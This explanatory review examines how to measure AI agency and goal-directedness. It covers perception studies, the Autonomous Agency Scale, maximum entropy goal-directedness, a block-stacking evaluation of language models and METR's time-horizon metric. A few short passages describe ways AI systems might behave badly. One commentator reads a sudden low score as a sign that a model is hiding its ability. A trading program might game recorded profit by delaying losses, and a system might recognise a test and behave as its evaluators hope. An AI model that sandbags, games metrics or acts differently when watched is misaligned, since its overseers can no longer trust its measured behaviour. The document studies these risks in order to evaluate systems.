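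| AI system's agency in the story | Cause: AI system | Cause: user | Blame: AI system | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants saw the system as the main cause once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well greatly increased its autonomy but made no significant difference to their ratings. These ratings would therefore be a poor scale of autonomy even if perception were a good guide to it. In the low-agency story, the user is also malicious, so his guilt changed along with the system's autonomy. Carro and Lagnado favour autonomy as the explanation, and they may be right, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the user's guilt.

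Two of the other studies show how much the ratings depend on things other than the system's behaviour. One reversed the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank. Participants rated that human above 92 as a cause, compared with 79.5 for the AI system that had made the same choice. The other described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI side chose the means, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, though his actions were the same.

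Participants in these experiments rated a few paragraphs of text, and no AI system took part, so the results describe readers' judgments. Those judgments are useful to Carro and Lagnado, who want to understand how people assign responsibility because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, but not to someone who has to report how autonomous a product is.

Dung sets this kind of research aside for the same reason: superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence which machines people think have mental states. Long and colleagues note that people more readily attribute minds to things that have eyes, look cute or move at about human speed. People also respond to behaviour that seems self-directed, which is a more reasonable clue. They can err in the other direction too, becoming less likely to see a mind in a behaviour when they think about the mechanism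 behind it. The same may be true of people who profit from treating something as an object. An evaluator who relies on impressions will probably rate the companion chatbot too high and the trading program too low.

### The Autonomous Agency Scale

Human likeness can also get into the rating form itself. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, July 2026) proposes rating systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. At level 2 a system follows preset rules or schedules, at level 4 it starts acting because of its own internal state, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. Each dimension gets an Active score, for when someone is using the system, and an Ambient score, for when nobody is.

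Presgraves reasonably objects that existing tests measure how capable a system is, how much work it could replace or how dangerous it might be. A system could score extremely well on all of them and still do nothing until someone prompts it. He wants to measure self-directed behaviour, and he says plainly that the scale does not measure consciousness or moral status. His best idea is the Idle-Gap Test, in which the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then watches whether the system still does anything. If it doesn't, its Ambient score cannot go above 3. This separates a system that starts things itself from one that only runs scheduled jobs, a distinction that marketing material can easily blur.

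But some of the scale's wording is about consciousness. Presgraves writes that cognitive autonomy measures whether a system has "an active inner life", and temporal persistence whether it "experiences time". His threshold tests are more modest, so this may be loose phrasing. The content of some items is a bigger problem. Emotional modelling counts towards social agency. Level 4 on self-awareness requires a system to actively defend a "coherent, continuous identity", and level 5 on social agency requires its relationships to be indistinguishable from human ones. A developer could probably get a companion chatbot to defend its identity with a few lines of instructions. The trading program would get nothing for social or creative agency, however much money it controlled.

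The published scores suggest that this separation matters. Presgraves rated six systems, and a companion called Airi came first, averaging 3.71 Active and 3.86 Ambient. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, averaged 2.29 and 0.57. In active use, however, Airi and all three task agents, Claude Code, Manus and Hermes, scored 4 on environmental agency and 3 on goal formation. Airi's Active lead over the task agents came entirely from the other five dimensions. Without social agency, creative agency and self-awareness, its lead over Manus shrinks from about 1.3 points to 0.75. Averages of ordered levels are crude, as Presgraves acknowledges, but they are good enough to show which items produce the gap.

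He also built Airi and was the only rater. He had eleven months of contact with it but scored the other five systems mainly from documentation. He discloses this and warns that a developer's investment in a system and people's readiness to see minds in machines could have affected his ratings.

Airi's high Ambient scores also depend on a judgement about its timer, which would normally count as a schedule and cap the system at level 2. Presgraves argues that a timer doesn't count if it only provides computing time and the content comes from the system's internal state in a way that the rule alone couldn't predict. He intends the scale to work without access to a system's internals, but this condition is hard to check from outside because a person who receives an unexpected message can't see where its content came from. Unpredictability alone isn't a sign of agency either, since Dung's robot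 chooses its movements at random and pursues no goal.

Some of the doubtful items include something useful that doesn't require the system to have a personality. A system that can detect when a customer is about to give up may settle more complaints, and an evaluator can credit that as goal complexity. Unrequested activity belongs under autonomy, provided the evaluator also records what goal it served.

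### Richer senses of agency

Several researchers think agency is connected to moral status or consciousness, but they usually mean something more specific by "agency" than Shavit and colleagues mean by "agenticness".

Long and colleagues argue that what they call robust agency may be a ground of moral status. They describe three levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those attitudes, and a rational agent can also ask whether they are justified and adopt principles of conduct. They claim there is a realistic possibility that some such capacity is enough for moral patienthood, even without consciousness, and that AI systems will have it by around 2035. They do not claim that anything with a goal matters morally, and they set aside thermostats and simple programs that learn noughts and crosses.

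Dung doesn't commit himself to this view, but he identifies which parts of agency it would require. A system that prefers nothing has no interests based on agency. A system that plans far ahead has long-term interests, and frustrating those may be part of what makes killing wrong. Having interests doesn't make them morally important, but reflection might, because a being that considers and endorses its own aims has arguably come to care about them. The moral argument therefore depends mainly on acting for reasons, which the working set leaves out. If the bank doubles the trading program's budget, the program becomes more agentic in the sense measured here, but no closer to being a moral patient.

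Definitions of agency can use words for mental states without implying feelings. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, consider autonomy and goal-directedness insufficient for agency. They also require that actions follow rationally from beliefs and desires, and that an observer can trace the actions back to them. But in their mathematical models, a belief is a set of probabilities for the states the world might be in, and a desire is a set of probabilities that favours some observations over others. A program can have both without being conscious.

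Consciousness researchers use agency as evidence of consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 properties to look for in AI systems from leading scientific theories of consciousness, and Long and colleagues reprint the list. One property is minimal agency, which means learning from feedback and selecting outputs in pursuit of goals, especially while responding flexibly when goals compete. Another, as *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out, requires a more demanding kind of agency, guided by beliefs that the system revises as it monitors its own thinking. The list also includes embodiment, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the key feature is a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs, not a physical body.

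This kind of agency can be very modest. A program that learns noughts and crosses by trial and error arguably meets the basic wording, though it affects nothing outside the game. Meeting an indicator of consciousness also proves little on its own. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) says that indicators change how likely a system is to be conscious but don't settle the question, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that people should stay undecided even about a system that meets all of them.

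*Position Paper* (2024), which proposes a design for AI agents that combine language, sensory input and action, confuses evidence for consciousness with a measurement of it. The paper argues that such an agent satisfies the agency and embodiment indicators of consciousness, and concludes that researchers can potentially quantify aspects of the agent's "consciousness". If evaluators then counted signs of consciousness towards agency, their reasoning would be circular, because each rating would raise the other. Researchers can use agency as evidence of consciousness only if they measure agency separately.

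The most fundamental objection comes from enactivism, an approach that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. Dung cites Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran for the claim that every living thing has goals in a minimal sense, since even a bacterium keeps itself intact by avoiding harmful substances. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets a stricter condition, that an agent must regulate its interactions with its environment in a way that helps sustain the agent. This condition is not restricted to living organisms, so a machine could meet it in principle. By this definition, a bacterium is an agent but the trading program is not, because the bank, rather than the program's own trading, keeps it running.

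A stricter view would limit agency to living things. Dung objects that this would exclude even an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a person, though he allows that research might show that agency does depend on biology. The enactivists may well be right about what makes a goal a system's own, but the bank would still need to know how much its program can trade without approval, and it couldn't learn that from a definition based on self-maintenance.

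### Questions to strike from a rating form

Several tempting questions measure something other than agenticness. Some have a useful question underneath, and others belong in a different assessment.

| Strike | Why | Ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system have an inner life? | No observation of its behaviour can settle this. | Nothing here; assess consciousness separately, as a probability. |
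| Does it deserve moral consideration? | The answer depends on disputed ethics as well as on the system. | Nothing here; assess moral status separately. |
| Does it have a stable personality, and does it defend it? | A developer can script this, and a powerful system may have no personality. | Can it resume a long task correctly after an interruption? |
| Does it understand people's feelings? | Only some goals require this skill. | Can it finish tasks that depend on it, such as settling a complaint? |
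| Does it have spontaneous thoughts? | Random output could pass for them. | What does it start without a request, and what goal does that serve? |
| Would it be to blame for an accident? | Answers change with the description of everyone else involved. | Which actions can it take without approval? |

Raters tend to respond to a friendly voice even when the questions are better. Presgraves proposes a months-long test for systems that score 4 or higher on every dimension and recommends blind raters for it. Blinding is just as useful for ordinary ratings. Raters can work from a record of what the system did, with its name and its remarks about itself removed. An evaluator can also test the procedure by giving the trading program a first name and a chatty manner, changing nothing else, and having new raters score it. If its scores go up, human likeness is still affecting them through either the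 form or the raters.

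## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Goal-directedness is the first of the five working dimensions. Comparing what different explanations of a behaviour predict is a better way to establish it than relying on raters' impressions, which are a poor guide. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives to its charger every evening. It may be trying to recharge, or it may be following a rule, such as turning left at every wall, that happens to lead to the charger. If someone moves the charger across the room, a robot that is trying to recharge should take a new route, while one that is following the rule should take the old one. Most tests of goal-directedness refine this comparison.

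### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what they know of its construction. From the design stance, they assume it will do what its designer intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. In Dennett's view, people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. Dung's minimal condition for goal-directedness is a version of this idea.

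Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics describes its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing program, they use the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. The intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals, can therefore be useful even for one that does no planning.

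Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An "agent" description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each description gives some probability to the behaviour that people have observed. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

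where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. If G is 3 in 1,000 and D is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system is an agent is 75 percent.

The test case was an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depended on what was in front of it and on its last move, which makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so more than 100 trillion possible rules. Because D is an average over all these rules, a single rule that fits perfectly has little effect on D until the object has made enough moves to rule out most of the others.

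The answer also depends on the observer, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. An observer who starts by giving more weight to simple rules needs more evidence before calling anything an agent. If the observer ignores computing time, a "rule" can contain a general-purpose planner. Describing behaviour by a goal can then be shorter than describing it by a rule, but at most by about the length of that planner.

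### Changing what the actions do

Watching a system is sometimes not enough to tell whether it is pursuing a goal, because a rule and a goal can predict the same behaviour in every situation seen so far. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, therefore relies on experiments to test whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

If an engineer rewired a house so that the thermostat's "on" signal cooled the rooms, the thermostat would keep switching on in the cold and make the house colder, so it fails the test. A person with the same controls would soon stop doing this. The Lisbon booking assistant would probably pass. If the airline's "cheapest first" button began to list the most expensive flights first, an assistant pursuing a low price would start reading from the bottom of the list, provided it could find out about the change.

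Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. The first uses experimental results to draw a graph of what causes what in a system, including how each part responds when another part works differently. The second converts that graph into a diagram of the agents and their decisions, and the third converts the diagram back into the graph. Researchers can use these algorithms to check whether their diagram of a system is accurate.

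The method has two drawbacks for someone who wants a score. A person must first label which variables describe mechanisms and which describe ordinary events, and the method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy means how unpredictable something is. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese, which is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse then goes towards the cheese or away from it.

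To calculate MEG, the evaluator chooses which variables count as the system's decisions, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Here the decision is the direction the mouse takes, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The evaluator then constructs a set of model mice, one for each average utility that a mouse could achieve, from never getting the cheese to always getting it. Each model mouse behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its average, so it includes no assumptions beyond the goal and a level of success. Finally, the evaluator finds the model that best predicts the real mouse and compares its predictions with random guessing:

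MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, m is one of the model policies, D is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

With two options, this reduces to something simple. There is a model mouse for every probability q of choosing the cheese. If the real mouse chooses it with probability p, a model's average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. With logarithms to base 2, random guessing scores −1, so

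MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 minus the binary entropy of p, measured in bits.

| Probability of going to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19 for p = 0.8 and 0.69 for certainty, which are the same values in different units.

In the last row, a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten scores as high as one that gets it nine times out of ten, because either result is unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, and most evaluators would want to use it.

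A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for cheese. It is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so the cheese doesn't help predict what it will do.

Doubling every value in the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. The highest possible score increases with the number of decisions and options, from 1 bit for the mouse's single choice to 20 bits for ten choices among four directions. Raw scores are therefore comparable only between systems that face the same decisions.

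If the evaluator doesn't know the utility function, MEG can be the highest score across a class of possible functions. For the mouse, only three functions matter, corresponding to wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and being indifferent to it. MacDermott and colleagues compared the known and unknown cases in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. When they made the system act at random more often, the scores in both cases fell towards zero.

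The experimenters then enlarged the target from one square to up to four, always using a system that behaved optimally. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed higher, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal the experimenters had set. The best-fitting goal may therefore not be the real one.

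One of their theorems concerns long-term goals. If a mouse can affect next week's food only through what it stores by tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's store must be at least as high as its score for next week's food. An evaluator can thus find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week, but can't tell from that evidence whether the mouse's goal is to have food next week or just to have a full store tomorrow.

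MEG is hard to use on real products. The evaluator must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough, and the calculation may be too large for complicated environments. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. Choosing the outcome is especially hard for a language model because its text is its own action. If the class of goals is broad enough, any system that behaves consistently gets the maximum score for having the goal of doing what it does.

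### How much of its ability a language model uses

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time could be half-hearted, or it could be trying hard with a poor sense of smell. MEG gives the same score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

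(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing the blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities should allow 16.8 cm, and it builds 16.2 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its abilities should allow, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. This differs from Shavit and colleagues' definition of agenticness, which requires a system to succeed.

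The hard part is estimating how well the model could do if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask equally well there. Every task involves three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A measurement of a block's height is typically off by about a tenth, but the model may measure any number of times.

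| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite disruptions | As above, plus building a given arrangement |
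| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

For information gathering, the simulation takes the true heights, adds errors like those the model made when its only task was to estimate heights, and picks the two blocks that then look tallest. In tasks that involve building two towers, an action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20 percent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia extract would appear.

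In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks. The gap was too small to be certain of.

The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

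The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar for how many measurements a model took when estimating a height and, except for the Gemini models, for how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, although all the evidence comes from stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results slightly, but they still fell short of its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

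Everitt and colleagues plotted the scores on a chart. *GDM paper*, a post in Thomas Kwa's shortform (a running series of brief online notes), puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent. If this commentator's figures are about right, the tasks were already too easy in 2025 to show whether later models are more goal-directed. The post also suggests that a sudden low score from a model known to be goal-directed may be a sign that the model is hiding what it can do.

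The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model underuses its abilities on the subtasks too, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. Longer conversations can also make language models less accurate. To test whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main problem. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Leaving out these runs, which occurred occasionally with the smaller models, may have raised those models' scores.

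Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, approach the same distinction differently, by trying to find out what the model believes and then judging its actions by those beliefs. They tested one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way through grids containing walls. It made more mistakes when the grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

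Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from the first model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were about 70 percent accurate and showed roughly where the model and its target were. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the target.

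That figure needs some caution, because on a grid with open space two of the four moves are often equally good, so some of the model's mistakes would look correct by chance even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move the target, its behaviour changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. It remains unclear whether the model uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

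### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

All these tests require the evaluator to make choices, such as which outcomes to count and what the system's abilities are. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test could avoid such choices. It starts from a definition of agency with four conditions, based mainly on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each condition depends on a prior commitment. The paper calls these commitments, taken together, a reference frame.

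An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt, but whether a system meets these conditions depends on the assessor's choices. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a causal model shows that a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the program counts.

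Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion from particular cases. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, its score for pursuing cheese is 0, the same as if it had wandered aimlessly. A mouse that does take the cheese could be after that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

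One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. A car's speed depends on the frame chosen, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed relative to the road. Evaluators can likewise specify their frame by stating whether the system includes its scaffold, which outcomes count, and what range of goals they considered. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

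Another reply is that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, attributing a goal to the broken thermostat adds nothing, because "it always outputs 20" predicts just as much. This standard narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because comparing rules with goals still depends on which descriptions the observer finds simple.

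An evaluator can also repeat the test in several reasonable frames and see whether the ranking of systems changes. Abel and colleagues argue that many systems count as agents in one frame but not in another. Reasonable frames could still agree on some comparisons. For example, it is hard to think of one in which a pocket calculator is more goal-directed than the Lisbon assistant. Their case is also a philosophical argument, with the formal proof left to later work. The objection seems right about absolute scores but much weaker against comparisons within a stated frame.

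### The active inference proposal

In April 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed a measure based on active inference, a theory from neurobiology. According to this theory, a system chooses actions that it expects will produce the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty.

Empowerment measures how much control a system has over what it will observe next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the system's actions and its next observations. If the system has three possible actions and each leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, it is 0.

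Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated maze. Cheese is placed at random in the left or right arm, and an electric shock in the other. A third location has an arrow pointing to the cheese. Entering either arm traps the system there. At the start, the system assigns both arms the same even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable choices and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the arrow first, it can tell the arms apart, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. They call these three states intermediate, low and high agency.

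The frame objection also applies to this proposal. Wilson and colleagues point out that in a standard software version of the maze, which also records the system's position, every action leads to different observations. Empowerment is then at its maximum before the system has learned anything. They suggest counting only the observations that the system has preferences about, but an evaluator must already know those preferences to do so.

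Empowerment is also a doubtful measure of goal-directedness. The same system gets three different scores in three places, and those scores would not change if it preferred the shock to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that takes preferences into account, but a system that prefers the cheese would then always score 0, because it would always choose the arrow first. They measure something closer to efficacy, or to how well the system understands its surroundings. They also wrote the system's beliefs and preferences into the simulation, whereas someone testing a commercial language model would have to discover them first.

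### Contrived goals and overlooked goals

Any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues jokingly suggest that a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Indifference to every outcome is also consistent with anything a system does. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an evaluator can guard against this by defining goals only over outcomes in the world, excluding the system's own actions, or by penalising complicated goals. The first is easier to apply because nobody has to decide how complicated a goal is.

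Overlooked goals are the more dangerous problem in practice. Everitt and colleagues score a model only on how it pursues the goal in its instructions. A model may also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which could explain why it took so few measurements. It would then get a low score for goal-directedness while pursuing another goal effectively.

Arghal and colleagues found a small example of this. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They could detect this tendency only because they had included a key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

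High scores can also mislead. A bank's trading program might seem to pursue profit but actually pursue the profit recorded in the accounts at the end of each day. On most days, the two goals predict the same trades. The bank could tell them apart by simulating a day on which the program can delay a loss until after the accounts close. If the program delays the loss, recorded profit is the better explanation.

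An evaluator can combine the predictive and causal approaches by listing rival goals, then creating circumstances in which they would lead to different actions. This works only for goals that someone has thought of. It can also fail if the system recognises the test, because a system with a different goal may benefit from behaving as its evaluators hope.

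## Measuring how complex and how long a goal the system can carry through

A thermostat falls far below the Lisbon booking assistant on goal complexity. Evaluators can rate this dimension by the structure of the goals a system handles or by how long the same work would take a person.

### Six levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goal complexity from GC.0 to GC.5 and give examples for the four middle levels. A pocket calculator would fit GC.0. A system at GC.5 might be able to revive a failing museum after working out for itself what should count as a revival.

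| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal | A pocket calculator |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | A program that summarises documents |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complicated sequence of actions | AlphaGo, which tries to win at Go |
| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5, which answers complicated requests |
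| GC.4 | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | A Waymo self-driving car, which weighs safety, speed and comfort |
| GC.5 | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | The museum reviver |

The levels reflect the structure of a goal more than its difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, yet AlphaGo ranks below ChatGPT-3.5 because winning at Go is a single goal. ChatGPT-3.5's GC.3 rating looks generous. That level requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex.

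GC.5 combines interpreting a vague request, which is clearly part of handling complex goals, with generating new goals, which is self-motivation. Agenticness doesn't require self-motivation, so an evaluator would do better to leave it out.

The scale also doesn't account for reliability. If an assistant divides every trip into flights, hotels and museum tickets but goes over budget on half the trips, the definitions don't specify whether it has reached GC.4.

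### Why no single count is enough

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several quantities that could make these ratings less subjective. Unfortunately, each of them fails on its own.

The number of steps a goal takes depends on the tools. Booking a flight might take forty clicks on a website or a single tool call. Renaming 10,000 files takes a thousand times as many steps as renaming ten, but the goal is hardly more complex.

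The number of subgoals depends on who writes the plan, since one person's "arrange transport" is another person's list of six errands.

The number of constraints is a poor measure of a goal's complexity because some constraints are much harder to meet than others. Planning four days in Lisbon for under 900 euros involves as many constraints as planning them for under 9,000, but it is harder. An extra constraint can even make the job easier. If the user names the hotel, the assistant no longer has to choose one.

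Another possible measure, the length of the goal's shortest possible description (its Kolmogorov complexity), does not reliably track how hard the goal is to achieve. For example, "prove the Riemann hypothesis" is much shorter than a long shopping list but far harder to carry out. There is also no program that can calculate this length in general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider classes of computational difficulty. These describe how quickly the work grows as a type of problem gets larger, so they are little help in measuring a one-off goal such as planning a holiday. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match both GC.3 and GC.4 to the class NP, so a goal's class wouldn't show which of those two levels it belongs to.

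Measuring a task by how long it takes a person avoids some of these problems. Extra steps, awkward trade-offs and tight budgets all tend to make it take longer, so time puts them on one scale without anyone having to count them.

### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time to define a score called the time horizon. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do.

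The initial set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data into another format takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

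Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, in a scaffold that let it run code. Software scored the attempts. For tasks with a range of scores, Kwa and colleagues chose a pass mark that represented human performance.

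Finally, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, and t is how long the task takes a human. Fitting chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

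By this method, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

### Reading the same curve at 80 percent

The formula can also give the task length at which a model succeeds with any other probability:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is the 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR (2026) lists a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite. Its 80 percent horizon on that suite was 27 minutes, 10.7 times shorter. The slope β is therefore ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.4, which reduces the odds by a third.

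| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 72 minutes | 69% |
| 145 minutes | 60% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 578 minutes | 40% |

Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. That number is not credible because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve, which is least trustworthy at the ends.

For the models in the original paper, the 80 percent horizon was only four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.5's flatter curve might mean that it is less consistent than those models, but the fitting method is part of the cause. METR (2026) explains that until March 2026 its calculation included a penalty that made every curve too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

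The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on very short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when models occasionally fail them, the fitted curve flattens. METR tested the effect by altering the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

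### Measurements up to September 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of the results, all from before the March correction:

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
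| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

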